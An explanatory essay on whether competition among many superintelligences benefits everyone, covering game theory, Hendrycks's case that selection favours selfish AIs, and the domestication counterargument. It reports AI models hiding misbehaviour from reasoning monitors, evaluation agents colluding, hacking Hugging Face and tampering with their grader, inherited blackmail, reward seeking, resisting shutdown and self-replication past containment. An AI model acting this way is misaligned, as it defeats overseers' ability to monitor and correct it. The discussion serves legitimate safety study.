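# Competition among superintelligences: whether it can benefit all sides or will displace human values

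## What the question asks

A superintelligence is an AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Much of the older writing on the subject imagined a single one that pulls ahead and then decides what happens to the world. But there could be many, built by different companies and governments, with different goals and comparable power. They would compete for computing power and energy, for customers, and perhaps for territory or military advantage.

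Competition among firms has brought people cheaper and better goods, while competition among states has brought them wars. Writers on AI disagree about which of these a rivalry among superintelligences would resemble, partly because they interpret the question differently.

### One ruler or many

In *What is a Singleton?*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2005) gave the name "singleton" to a single agent or authority that can settle all major matters and prevent any challenge to itself, from inside or outside. A world dictatorship, a democratic world republic or a sufficiently powerful machine would all qualify. A singleton can contain a great variety of people and projects, as a liberal state does. On Bostrom's account, all singletons can solve global coordination problems, such as arms races. When an ordinary state ruins itself, other states can overtake it, take in its emigrants or show its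 people a better model. The drawback of a singleton is that nobody is left to do this if it turns out to be a bad one.

A multipolar world has several powerful agents, none of which can dictate to the rest. (Scholars of international relations use the word only for more than two centres of power; writers on AI often use it for any number above one, as a definition on the EA Forum (2021) notes.) In late 2026 such a world is a real possibility. Several leading developers have models of similar ability and already run them in large numbers as agents, programs that carry out long tasks on their own. A multipolar world might not last. Bostrom thought it more likely than not that intelligent life from Earth would eventually end up under a singleton.

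### Better for whom, and compared with what

An interaction is positive-sum if it raises the total payoff of a given group relative to a given baseline, and negative-sum if it lowers that total. People who use these terms usually specify neither the group nor the baseline.

Suppose two AIs make a trade, and each gains 3 units of whatever it wants. The trade uses land and electricity that people were using, so people lose 1 unit. The total gain is still 5 units, so the trade is positive-sum even though people are worse off. If the AIs gave people 2 of their 6 units, everyone would gain. The positive total makes this transfer possible, but it doesn't give the AIs a reason to make it.

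The baseline matters just as much. These figures compare the trade with a world in which the AIs leave each other and the people alone. If the real alternative was a fight over the same land that would have left people 4 worse off, the trade leaves them 3 better off than the fight would have. So anyone who claims that competition among AIs benefits everyone has to say who counts as everyone and what would have happened otherwise.

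Three questions come apart here:

- Do the competitors waste value by fighting?
- Do good values keep their share of influence?
- Do human beings share in the gains?

In the 2025 talk *Can goodness compete?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith distinguishes waste from loss of influence, and says that Scott Alexander's essay on competition, *Meditations on Moloch*, does not separate them well enough. Carlsmith calls competition wasteful when it leaves every participant worse off than some available alternative would have. For example, two rivals might pile up weapons when both would rather have kept small arsenals and spent the savings elsewhere. The solution is coordination, and Carlsmith is fairly hopeful about it because nobody wants the waste.

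Good values can lose influence without any waste of that kind. People generally use "human values" to mean what they care about for its own sake: conscious experience, love, beauty, leisure, the relief of suffering. Carlsmith imagines a rival with "locust-like" values, which wants only to grow and to consume resources as fast as possible. Such a rival might burn up a whole galaxy to reach the next one slightly sooner. An agent that wanted to do something with the galaxy would not, and might fall behind. A treaty would not help, because burning the resources is what the rival wants. Whether burning them would make the rival faster depends on the physics of space travel, on which Carlsmith claims no expertise, but the example shows that agreement among competitors cannot solve every problem that competition raises.

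Whether humans share in the gains is a separate question. Carlsmith distinguishes the labour, the values directing the labour, and the things valued. When a parent hires a security guard, the guard does the work, the parent's love directs it, and the children benefit. Carlsmith expects biological human labour to become hopelessly uncompetitive once AI is good enough. On this view, that need not be a disaster, because AIs could work for people as the guard works for the parent. But human values could also succeed while humans suffer a catastrophe, if a society of AIs kept love and beauty going among themselves and left human beings with nothing.

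### The prisoner's dilemma

How could clever agents end up with an outcome that none of them wants? The usual model is a game that Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher studied at the RAND Corporation in 1950, and whose history and mathematics the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) sets out. In the familiar story two prisoners must each decide whether to confess. Two AIs that have agreed to limit their weapons face the same choice. Each can keep the agreement (cooperate) or secretly break it (defect), and neither sees the other's move in time to react. With illustrative numbers, and A's payoff written first, the game looks like this:

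| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **A defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B cooperates, A gets 3 by cooperating and 5 by defecting. If B defects, A gets 0 by cooperating and 1 by defecting. Defecting gives A more whatever B does, and the same holds for B. So both defect and get 1 each, when both could have had 3. The same result follows from any payoffs ordered T > R > P > S. Here T (for "temptation") is what a player gets by defecting while the other cooperates, and S (for "sucker") is what the other then gets. Two cooperators get R (for "reward") each, and two defectors get P (for "punishment") each. Greater intelligence alone does not help, because the reasoning that leads both players to defect contains no mistake.

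Peaceful trade has the same structure. In the encyclopedia's example, Bill has a blue cap and wants a red one, while Rose has a red cap and wants a blue one. Both would gain by swapping, but each would do better still by keeping one cap and receiving the other. So if each must decide alone whether to hand a cap over, neither does. A market needs something to overcome this problem, such as courts, reputations or the prospect of future business. Repetition can help because a player who expects more rounds has something to lose by cheating. When Flood and Dresher had two colleagues play the game a hundred times, the pair did not defect in every round. The mathematician John Nash, commenting on the result, pointed out that indefinite repetition makes a difference.

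The table includes only the two AIs, and cooperation between them can be bad for everyone else. If they are sellers who cooperate by keeping prices high, their customers would much prefer that they defect. *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which pricing algorithms learned to hold prices above the competitive level without explicit communication.

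Fighting between AIs can also harm people, even when no AI is trying to hurt them. Trivedi and colleagues imagine a Friday evening in San Francisco in 2027, when three rival booking systems have learned to make phantom reservations to secure tables for their own users. The restaurants' AIs respond by overbooking, and pricing algorithms treat the phantom demand as real. Restaurants that are listed as fully booked have empty tables, and hundreds of people cannot get dinner, although every system has done what its designers asked.

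### When winners multiply

The prisoner's dilemma suits a world with a handful of powerful AIs that watch one another. With millions of AIs, the natural question is which kinds become more common. Evolutionary game theory studies which strategies spread when successful ones are copied more often. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evolutionary Game Theory* (2002) explains that the copying need not be biological. If individuals compare their results with those of others picked at random, and switch to a strategy with a higher payoff with a probability proportional to the difference in payoff, the population follows the same equation that biologists use for breeding. In that equation, a strategy's share in the next generation is its present share multiplied by its payoff and divided by the average payoff.

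If 90 per cent of a large population cooperate, 10 per cent defect and everyone meets at random, the payoffs in the table above give a cooperator 2.7 on average (0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 0) and a defector 4.6 (0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 1). The population's average is 2.89. In the next generation cooperators make up 0.9 × 2.7 / 2.89, or about 84 per cent, and in the one after that about 75 per cent, and their share keeps shrinking towards zero. Defectors earn more than cooperators at every step, but their spread lowers the population's average payoff from 2.89 towards 1.

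That result depends heavily on players meeting at random. Martin Nowak and Robert May placed players on a grid where they met only their neighbours, and the outcome then depended on the payoffs. With a temptation of 2.8 and a reward of 1.1, defectors took over the grid. With the temptation at 1.2, cooperators and defectors coexisted indefinitely, although defecting was still the better move in any single encounter. So the theory does not show that nice strategies lose in general, because much depends on who meets whom.

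Selection requires only three conditions, which the biologist Richard Lewontin (1970) drew from Darwin's argument in *The Units of Selection*. Individuals must differ (variation), some variants must survive and multiply faster than others (differential fitness), and offspring must resemble their parents in how well they do (heritability of fitness). Writers on AI often call the last condition retention, because a new AI can resemble an older one without being born to it.

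AIs could meet all three conditions for natural selection. Models differ in their goals and skills, developers build new models by adapting old ones or imitating a competitor's, and some models attract far more users than others. An AI's fitness is the rate at which it is copied, kept or imitated compared with other AIs. A model may have high fitness because it is useful, but also because it flatters its users or because nobody can work out how to switch it off.

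Lewontin also observed that the conditions do not include scarcity. Two strains of bacteria growing in more broth than they can eat still undergo selection if one divides faster. The same would be true of AIs, so abundance alone would not stop selection among them. The conditions can also be met when people do the selecting, as when a farmer breeds from the calmest cows. Much of the argument about AI is over whether people will continue to do the selecting, as the farmer does.

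### Two races, not one

The phrase "AI race" usually refers to the development race, in which firms or states try to build advanced AI before their rivals do. The competitors are people and their institutions rather than superintelligences. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, argue that a contest between the United States and China carries three dangers. A state may lose the race. The race may start a war, because each side fears that the other is about to gain a decisive advantage. Hurry may also lead to carelessness about safety, and humans may lose control to the AIs, so that no state wins.

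The race to develop AI affects how many AIs end up as rivals. Beren Millidge's essay *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism* (2026) gives a rough condition for a singleton, a single dominant AI: an AI that improves itself must double its abilities in much less time than its makers' lead over the next developer. If training a successor takes three to six months and the lead is also a matter of months, the front-runner gets through very few rounds of improvement before others catch up. Millidge tentatively concludes that close races make a singleton less likely. The argument would be weaker if AIs could improve without retraining, or if a cyberattack crippled the other laboratories while the lead lasted.

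The other way concerns what the AIs are like. Developers who cut corners may release AIs whose goals nobody has checked, and any later selection would start from those AIs. Game theorists have modelled when racing developers choose unsafe AI, and their results depend heavily on their assumptions. What developers expect to happen after the race also affects how much risk they take. If they expect the first superintelligence to take everything, finishing second looks like a calamity and almost any risk looks worth taking. Millidge points out that if the world is going to be multipolar anyway, a developer a few months behind loses some market share, so the case for recklessness is much weaker.

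### Five answers

Five positions dominate the debate. The most pessimistic is that natural selection will favour selfish AIs, meaning AIs whose behaviour spreads their own kind at others' expense, whether or not anybody intends it. Others argue that people will choose which AIs to copy, much as breeders choose dogs, and will end up with AIs that are useful and tame. A third position, from Alexander's essay, is that competition strips away whatever does not help to win, including love and leisure, even when every competitor would rather keep it. Optimists about markets reply that competition has long produced innovation and cooperation, and they expect people to benefit from it again. Finally, some think that superintelligences would rarely fight, because they would be clever enough to see how much they would lose by fighting and would bargain instead.

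## The case that selection will favour selfish AIs

The AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks gave the most pessimistic of the five positions its standard form in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023). Many earlier warnings about AI involved a mistake, in which somebody trains a powerful system badly and it ends up with the wrong goal. Hendrycks thinks things could go wrong without any such mistake. Even if some developers succeeded in building AIs that put people first, others would build less scrupulous AIs, and those would spread.

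The argument starts from Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection: AIs will vary, later AIs will resemble earlier ones, and some kinds will spread faster than others. Its fourth premise is that such selection usually rewards selfish behaviour.

There will probably be many AIs, with variation among them. Armies, companies and households want different things from AI, and a mixed group of models tends to be more accurate than a single one.

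A new AI can resemble earlier ones without being a copy of them. Developers who train a model from scratch still reuse the designs, data and training environments that worked last time. They may also train it on the answers of an existing "teacher" model, and traits inherited this way can be hard to remove. In *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, Engels and Nanda (2026) studied three odd traits in a version of Google's Gemini: negative emotion, confusion about the date, and a readiness to blackmail people in a contrived test. The date confusion and the blackmail came largely from the teacher. For some small sets of prompts, deleting the prompts from the training data did not remove either trait, but having a different teacher answer them did. An AI can therefore inherit behaviour that its developers never wanted and have tried to filter out.

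As for unequal spread, an AI can outlast its rivals without being more useful. Hendrycks imagines a company with two AIs, one easy to switch off and the other so built into daily work that switching it off would be a nuisance. The company is more likely to remove the first.

Hendrycks defines selfishness by what an agent does, not by what it intends. Male lions often kill cubs fathered by other males, because the mother will then mate again sooner. They need no malice to do this, and a gene for kindness to all cubs would soon die out. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) describes an AI that leaves many people jobless as behaving selfishly in the same sense, even if the AI has no idea what a human being is.

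People could in principle pick the AIs they like, but Hendrycks expects competition to stop them. In his scenario, managers check an AI's work carefully at first, but after months without an error, the company drops the checks to save money. Eventually AIs design their own successors, and people lose their say over what those successors are like.

### The agent told not to get caught

Suppose one company tells its AI "don't break the law", and a less responsible rival tells its own AI "don't get caught breaking the law". The two AIs might behave identically almost every day, but the rival's can do everything the law-abiding one can and can also break the law when that is profitable and would go undetected. Hendrycks concludes that agents with weaker constraints will generally do better, so more companies will use them.

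The logic is sound for a single decision in which nobody else reacts, but people do react to what an agent is able to do. In the example of the two caps, Rose would hand hers over first if she knew that Bill couldn't cheat. Similarly, an AI known to be incapable of fraud might win business that a more flexible AI could not. This helps only if customers can tell the difference, though, and an AI willing to break the law when it won't be caught might also be good at seeming honest.

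Punishment also works differently on software. *Alignment by Socialization* (Brennan, Lo and Zhao, 2026) models a population of copies of one AI, all facing the same situation. In each generation the environment rewards either finishing a task or obeying a rule of conduct, and only the copies that chose the rewarded action reproduce. If the environment rewards the task 80 per cent of the time, a single copy does best by always choosing the task. But if every copy does this, the population dies out the first time the environment rewards the rule. Long-run growth is highest when 80 per cent choose the task and 20 per cent obey the rule, even though a given copy then succeeds only 68 per cent of the time (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2).

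Law-breaking that is advantageous on average could still be a losing strategy if one scandal led governments to ban every copy of an AI at once. I wouldn't put too much weight on this, since a company that can pay a fine and carry on doesn't face anything like extinction. Selection in this theoretical model also produces a population that obeys the rule only about as often as obeying is advantageous.

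### How fast a trait can spread

Behind the argument stands the Price equation, which George Price, a chemist who turned to evolutionary theory, published in 1970. Gardner (2020), in *Price's equation made clear*, gives it in a form equivalent to this:

Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) + E(w Δz)

Here z is the amount of some trait that an individual has, z̄ is the population's average, and Δz̄ is the change in that average from one generation to the next. An individual's relative fitness, w, is its contribution to the next generation divided by the average contribution. The selection term, Cov(w, z), is the covariance of fitness and the trait, which is positive when individuals with more of the trait leave more successors. In the transmission term, Δz is the difference in the trait between an individual and its successors, and E takes the average over the population, with fitter individuals counting for more.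 This term covers every change that doesn't come from some individuals leaving more successors than others.

Suppose that 10 per cent of AIs cut corners on safety, with a fitness of 1.1, and the rest don't, with a fitness of 1.0. Let z be 1 for a corner-cutter and 0 for any other AI, so z̄ is the corner-cutters' share. Average fitness is 0.1 × 1.1 + 0.9 × 1.0 = 1.01, so a corner-cutter's relative fitness is 1.1/1.01, or about 1.089. The covariance is 0.1 × 1.089 − 0.1, or about 0.009. If successors are exactly like their predecessors, the transmission term is zero, and the share rises from 10 per cent to 10.9 per cent.

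The ratio of corner-cutters to other AIs grows by a tenth in every generation. It starts at 1 to 9 and reaches 1 to 1 after about 23 generations, when 1.1ⁿ = 9. After another 23, corner-cutters make up about 90 per cent of the AIs.

How many years this takes depends on what counts as a generation. If each generation is a new model that takes three to six months to produce, 23 generations take roughly six to twelve years. Hendrycks imagines AIs that rewrite their own code hundreds or thousands of times an hour. At that rate, the change could be over before anybody noticed it.

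Redesign can counteract selection through the transmission term. In this example, developers could hold the share of corner-cutters at 10 per cent by finding about 8 per cent of them in each generation and retraining their successors to stop. Doing this for one in eleven would make the share shrink from any starting level. If cutting corners doubled an AI's fitness, they would have to do it for half to get the same result. Finding corner-cutters is also harder if the successful ones are those that hide it. Careless retraining can even make things worse by turning safe AIs into corner-cutters.

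### Does selfishness follow?

Hendrycks's slides for *Introduction to ML Safety* (2024) describe some misalignment as inevitable given natural selection. The Price equation can't support so strong a claim. As Gardner stresses, it is true by definition and predicts nothing until somebody supplies the numbers. Variation, resemblance and unequal spread guarantee that some trait will become more common, but they don't determine which one. A farmer who breeds from the calmest cows, for example, gets calmer cows.

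The premise that selection rewards selfishness therefore needs its own support, and its broad definition of selfishness is a problem. Hendrycks calls an AI selfish if it is kind to similar AIs but not to people, because this helps its own kind of information to spread. An AI that automates a job also counts. By that definition, a tractor that replaced farmhands would be selfish too. Selection will quite plausibly favour AIs that are selfish in this sense, but it doesn't follow that they will deceive people or seize power. To show that they will, we would need evidence about which methods of spreading work.

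Market success is also a doubtful stand-in for fitness. When a model sells well, its developer gets the money and decides what the next model will be like. The developer may keep whatever made the old model popular and remove what embarrassed the company. Buyers don't always reward bad behaviour, either. Web browsers are one of Hendrycks's own examples of evolution outside biology, and Internet Explorer lost its users partly because of its reputation for being unstable and insecure. Markets are much worse at punishing faults that buyers can't see or harms that fall on other people, and the argument is strongest for those.

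*The Selfish Machine*, by the philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich, argues that even a ruthless market might favour docile AIs because people choose which AIs to use. Hendrycks anticipated this objection. In his view, a company under pressure picks the AI that keeps it in business, so its choice is natural selection carried out by people. Three specialists have since taken up the question in *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, according to Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026).

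The economist Tyler Cowen complained in Marginal Revolution's *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?* (2023) that the argument used no formal models, although evolutionary biology and economics are full of them. The complaint was fair, and researchers have begun to address it. Besides the model of copied agents, Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a way to measure which training pressures make a given trait more common. But that paper deals with selection within training, while most of the argument is about selection between rival products.

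### Why cooperation might leave people out

Evolution has also produced much cooperation. Vampire bats feed hungry members of their group, and humans help strangers. Hendrycks reviews the usual explanations and argues that the same mechanisms would lead AIs to cooperate with one another but do little for people.

Direct reciprocity means helping somebody who can help you in return later. In the prisoner's dilemma above, the payoffs are 3 for mutual cooperation, 1 for mutual defection and 5 for cheating a cooperator. If q is the probability that another round follows, and a cheated partner never cooperates again, steady cooperation is worth 3/(1 − q) on average and cheating from the start is worth 5 + q/(1 − q). Cooperation does at least as well as cheating as long as q is at least 0.5.

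Suppose the partner is a human with little to offer a superintelligence, so that mutual cooperation gives the AI only 1.1. With the other payoffs unchanged, q must be at least 0.975. If cooperation with people gives the AI no more than mutual defection does, no amount of repetition makes cooperation worthwhile for it. Hendrycks compares this to our relations with ravens, with whom we rarely cooperate because they can do so little for us.

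In indirect reciprocity, people help those who have a reputation for helping others. Hendrycks dismisses it on the same grounds, a little too quickly. If an AI broke its promises to people, other AIs might worry that it would break its promises to them too. But they might not judge it by how it treats people, just as few people distrust a neighbour for eating beef.

Kin selection explains why animals make sacrifices for relatives. A gene for helping can spread if the relatives who benefit tend to carry it too. Under Hamilton's rule, this happens when relatedness exceeds the helper's loss divided by the recipient's gain. (Hendrycks states the inequality the wrong way round, but his conclusion doesn't depend on it.) If the helper loses 1 and the recipient gains 4, relatedness has to be above 0.25. Relatedness is close to 1 between two copies of the same AI and close to 0 between an AI and a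 human, so kin selection would make AIs favour one another.

Group selection can favour cooperation, because groups whose members help each other can beat groups whose members don't. For it to favour cooperation between AIs and people, a group containing both would have to beat a group of AIs alone, and it won't if the people only slow it down. Competition between groups can also make them vicious to outsiders, as it does with chimpanzees. Gardner explains that kin selection and group selection are two ways of dividing up the same covariance, so anyone who has rejected one for lack of shared traits has largely rejected the other. Beren Millidge is more hopeful about cooperation under competition.

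Hendrycks points out that very intelligent AIs would reason their way to treating us well only if three things are true: reason can discover moral truths, those truths are good for human beings, and AIs will act on them. A utilitarian AI, which wants as much happiness as possible, might decide that digital minds use space and energy more efficiently than we do. A Kantian AI might refuse to kill or lie to us but otherwise take no interest in how our lives go. AIs might also know what is right and not do it, as many people do.

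### Incentives, consciences and coalitions

Hendrycks finds three other mechanisms more promising, and would use them together because each has holes.

The incentives that shape an AI during training, its rewards and penalties, often favour something slightly different from what the trainer wanted. In 1908, the story goes, a dog in Paris got a steak for rescuing a child from the Seine, and after several more rescues people realised that it was pushing the children in. Clever agents can also behave well only while they are being watched, as Volkswagen's cars did during emissions tests. Brennan and colleagues cite direct evidence of this in AI from a 2025 experiment, in which Baker and colleagues penalised models for misbehaviour that showed up in their written reasoning. Under strong enough pressure, the models kept misbehaving but stopped writing it down.

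Fixed penalties have another weakness in Brennan and colleagues' model. An AI that weighs a task against a rule using fixed weights will break the rule if the task is valuable enough, even in situations where people never want it broken.

Hendrycks describes an artificial conscience, a separate module that examines each action the AI is considering and blocks the immoral ones. It is meant to work even when nobody is watching. Brennan and colleagues find that a hard prohibition of this kind survives later experience, while a learned rule can wear away if the AI is later trained only to finish tasks. This also means that experience can't correct a mistaken prohibition.

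Experiments on whether good traits last in AI models have had mixed results. In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (2026), Jagadeesh and colleagues at OpenAI rewarded a model for beneficial traits such as truthfulness, then trained it on harmful material. Its scores on three broad tests of alignment fell by an average of 0.26 points less than those of a model that hadn't had the reward training. The comparison model had no other training in place of that stage, so the experiment doesn't show whether the good traits or the extra training made the difference. In *Beneficial Trait RL*, Samyani and Jozdien (2026) reproduced the main improvements in behaviour on one open model but got much weaker results on others.

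Some traits are more fragile than others. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) describes models trained to prefer certain things, including cheese and American products or companies. After further training on harmless prompts, with no reward opposing either preference, the preference for cheese stayed at 90 per cent or above, while the pro-American one ended anywhere from 19 to 89 per cent. Severe misalignment stayed at or below 0.5 per cent, but a developer who keeps retraining a model for other purposes could still wear down part of its character by accident.

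The remaining mechanism is a coalition. The anthropologist Christopher Boehm argued that early humans avoided domination by the strongest because the rest banded together against would-be tyrants. Hendrycks proposes that cooperative AIs, with human help, do the same to AIs that try to seize power. This works only while no single AI is stronger than all the others combined. The coalition might also turn on people, so we would need to remain part of it. Hendrycks admits that evolutionary pressure would work against any arrangement that made powerful AIs depend on us.

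### Has competition been eroding safety?

In 2023 Hendrycks claimed that the process was already under way. Each new kind of AI system could do more than the last but was less well understood. IBM's chess program Deep Blue, which beat the world champion in 1997, followed explicit rules that its engineers could inspect. AlphaZero taught itself chess by playing against itself, and the same method worked for other games, but nobody could tell from the program why it chose its moves. Large language models then picked up abilities that their developers had neither planned nor predicted. Within days of ChatGPT's release, users had got it to explain how to build a bomb.

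It is less clear that competition was to blame, because a monopolist would also have preferred the method that worked. Deep Blue was harmless mainly because it could only play chess.

Since then, the prediction that people would give AIs more freedom to act has held up well. Brennan and colleagues describe an evaluation at OpenAI in the summer of 2026, in which about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them helped break into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Much of their activity went into understanding, fooling or tampering with the system that graded them. Hendrycks warned about this sort of behaviour, but we can't tell from this case whether selection produced it. Investigators also found agents that refused to join in, and some that helped others even though they had nothing to gain.

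A more direct test is whether training itself makes models more inclined to please the grader. In July 2026 Apollo Research and OpenAI reported that it did in one of OpenAI's models. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) applied the same test to Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after this kind of training, and did not find the effect. So the pressure may depend on how a developer trains its models, which would leave room for the redesign that the transmission term allows. Experiments on single models can't show whether developers will undertake that redesign when a rival is close behind.

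## The case that human choice will shape AIs

In *The Selfish Machine*, Boudry and Friederich accept that AIs meet Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection. But dogs meet those conditions too, and most dogs are gentle with people, because people decided which ones would breed and tended to kill the ones that bit.

Boudry and Friederich think Hendrycks uses "natural selection" in two senses. To show that AIs will undergo it, he uses Lewontin's definition, which is broad enough to include a farmer choosing calm cows to breed. He then predicts that AIs will be selfish based on what happens in the wild, where nobody chooses which animals breed. Hendrycks explains in an appendix that the difference between selection by people and selection in the wild has little theoretical importance in biology. That's reasonable if the question is whether a population is evolving, but the difference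 matters a great deal for predicting how its members will behave.

On this view, whether AIs are domesticated or feral depends on who controls their reproduction. AIs are domesticated as long as people choose which ones to copy and for what traits. They are feral if they copy themselves and selection among them happens without human choice. Some cases fall in between, such as house cats, which biologists often regard as only partly domesticated because most choose their own mates. So far AIs have been closer to domesticated than feral, because GPT-4 didn't produce GPT-5 by competing in the wild and making slightly different copies of itself.

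### More and less Darwinian

A population can meet Lewontin's conditions and still evolve very differently from animals in the wild. The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith proposed placing evolving populations in a "Darwinian space", with a dimension for each way they can resemble or depart from a textbook case. The dimensions include how faithfully parents pass on their traits, whether small changes in design bring small changes in success, and how far success depends on an individual's own features instead of luck. Many populations sit at the edges of this space. For example, an empire can outgrow its neighbours without having offspring, and most computer viruses copy themselves without mutating.

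Boudry and Friederich argue that AI development is very different from textbook natural selection. Engineers can design a new model from scratch instead of waiting for small chance changes to accumulate. Developers also borrow from competitors, so a model inherits features from many sources rather than from a single lineage. Most importantly, the people who choose among models have some idea of what a change will do.

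The borrowing seems a weak reason for comfort. Bacteria often become resistant to antibiotics by picking up genes that unrelated bacteria have already evolved, and Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* describes how an AI might similarly work out what it needs to replicate and then find code that does it. That would be less Darwinian than waiting for a lucky mutation, but much faster. So the case for domestication rests mostly on the foresight of whoever does the selecting, which Boudry and Friederich also consider the most important dimension.

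### What the breeder wants

Some breeders have bred dogs to fight. Similarly, if an army kept whichever AIs were best at killing, those AIs would be fully domesticated and extremely dangerous. Boudry and Friederich say that "domesticated" doesn't mean "safe". Their argument therefore depends on the people in control wanting docile AIs, and continuing to want them when a rival offers something more profitable.

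People who think human choice will shape AIs find some encouragement in older technologies. Airlines compete fiercely, yet flying has become much safer, because passengers care about safety, regulators insist on it and investigators study every accident. The bombing of a Pan Am flight over Lockerbie in 1988 exposed serious security failures, and the legal settlements helped to bankrupt the airline. Nuclear power is now one of the safest energy sources per unit of energy, even counting the accidents, although critics once expected competition among operators to lower safety standards.

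These cases show that competition doesn't always make a technology more dangerous. But a plane crash is public and kills the airline's own customers, whereas an AI that quietly misleads its users, or harms people who never bought it, may do very little damage to its developer's business.

Boudry and Friederich acknowledge two further differences between nuclear reactors and AI. First, a nuclear regulator can concentrate on a few well-understood failures, such as loss of coolant, while a general-purpose AI can go wrong in more ways than anyone can list. They reply that wide use of AI will bring many kinds of tests and rules, each a selection pressure that somebody chose. Second, engineers understand reactors far better than they understand the inside of a large model. Here they point out that people bred animals and crops for thousands of years without knowing about DNA, though this sometimes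 went badly, as when a dormant gene became active again and made a variety of potato poisonous.

Boudry and Friederich argue that selection by people, even in a ruthless market, gives no particular reason to expect AIs that crave survival and dominance. Their claim is only about selfishness. They don't promise that AI will be safe, since an AI could be harmful without being selfish, just as a potato can be poisonous.

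Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks about what would happen without human control. If AIs copied themselves unsupervised and competed for computing time and money over many generations, they would expect the AIs to fight any attempt to switch them off, which they call a grave danger. They illustrate it with Pedro Domingos's scenario of a walled park where millions of robots battle for control of a factory and the winners get to reproduce.

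### Breeding for milk and breeding for intelligence

In *Evolvable AI*, published in *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in April 2026, two evolutionary biologists and an AI researcher (Müller, Steels and Szathmáry) argued that this danger is closer than it looks. They are concerned with AI whose parts, learning rules and conditions of use can evolve. They distinguish "breeder" scenarios, in which people set the criteria and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises in an open environment that nobody controls. These correspond closely to domestication and ferality.

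In Tierra, a digital world built by the biologist Tom Ray, self-copying programs competed for memory and processing time. No human scored them, and the programs that got themselves copied most successfully became more common. Parasites evolved that used other programs' code to copy themselves, followed by hyper-parasites that exploited the parasites. Nobody designed these strategies, and the programs had almost no intelligence. But they were tiny and ran in an environment built for them. A large AI needs expensive hardware that somebody owns, so it would be much harder for it to survive outside human control.

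A replicator also doesn't have to be clever to be harmful. *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, a summary from Szathmáry's institute, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, gives the example of rabies, a simple virus that manipulates the mammals it infects. This is why Müller and colleagues think evolvable AI could become dangerous well before it matches human intelligence.

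They also warn that imperfect containment selects for programs that can evade it, as antibiotics select for resistant bacteria. Suppose a million feral programs are loose and 1,000 of them are good at hiding. A sweep destroys 99 per cent of the ordinary programs but only half of the hiders, which leaves 9,990 ordinary programs and 500 hiders. A second sweep leaves about 100 and 250. Only 350 of the million programs remain, but most of them are hiders. If they copy themselves back up to a million, the next sweep will destroy about 64 per cent of them, compared with 99 per cent in the first.

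Their main objection to the comparison with farm animals is that developers select AIs for intelligence, and people can control other species because people are more intelligent. Breeding cows to give more milk doesn't make them better at escaping, but each successful round of selecting for smarter AIs could make the next round harder to control.

### The dispute over open models and deception

Boudry's *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* answers these arguments at length. He condensed it into a commentary, which the same journal published in July 2026 with a short reply from the three researchers.

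Boudry argues that selecting machines for intelligence doesn't necessarily make them harder to control, and his example is chess. Programmers have selected chess computers for skill for decades, and the machines now beat every grandmaster but are no harder to control. He argues that a desire to dominate has to come from deliberate programming or from thousands of generations of blind selection. The chess example is weaker than it sounds, because a chess program can only play chess. Boudry is right that the ability to escape is different from a motive for escaping, but an assigned task can supply the motive. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face were preoccupied with their grader and didn't need an evolved desire for power to do it.

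Müller and colleagues also object that domestication assumes centralised control. Anybody can download, copy and modify an open-weight model, so hobbyists, companies and criminals all take part in selection. They think this looks more like ecology than farming. Boudry replies that having many breeders is normal, since medieval farmers produced crop varieties without any central programme. He expects AIs to diversify instead of converging on one selfish type, because different people want different things.

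This is a good answer to the claim that open models will generally become selfish, but it is less helpful if a single bad type can do great damage. The more developers there are, the more likely it is that one of them will produce an AI that copies itself, deliberately or by accident. Software can spread around the world in a weekend, much faster than a vicious breed of dog could.

Selection also continues after a model leaves its developer. A company may breed for docility, and a social media platform may then favour whichever version keeps people scrolling or slips past filters. Boudry accepts this but doesn't call it natural selection. He compares it to tobacco companies designing cigarettes to be addictive, where the harm comes from people pursuing a profit. That seems right as a matter of biology, but the distinction doesn't reduce the harm. A world full of AIs that people have bred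 to exploit one another's weaknesses would be bad for human values even without blind evolution.

The disagreement about deception is sharper. Müller and colleagues argued in the original paper that AIs already show some skill at deceiving, and that safety training can leave hidden triggers in place, so the people selecting AIs can't tell which ones are safe. Boudry regards most apparent deception as storytelling. A model trained on human writing will portray a scheming machine if the scenario calls for one, just as it will write a declaration of love for a romance. He adds that developers retrain models that behave badly, so deception currently reduces fitness.

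Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) say in *Reply to Boudry* that deception gives an AI leverage over people whether the deception evolved or came from training. Boudry responds in *What Does AI Want?* that real deception requires a stake in the outcome. A moth whose wings mimic something else doesn't know it is deceiving anything, but its genes become more common if the trick works. Boudry thinks a deployed language model has nothing comparable to gain.

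That last point isn't quite true. As Brennan and colleagues describe, a customer may give the next job to the instance of an AI that finished the last one, and a platform may cut off an instance that breaks a rule. An instance that hid its rule-breaking would stay in use. In any case, deception can fool an inspector however it arose. Boudry is more convincing in saying that none of this shows deceptive AIs outbreeding honest ones over many generations, which a properly Darwinian account would need.

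It is harder to say how soon AIs could go feral. Müller and colleagues cite experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without being explicitly told to, and others in which models exploited weaknesses in a computer to make unauthorised copies. They argue that these abilities make evolution possible, not that evolution produced them. Boudry agrees that some AIs will probably go feral eventually, through accident or malice, and he supports a ban on releasing self-replicating agents.

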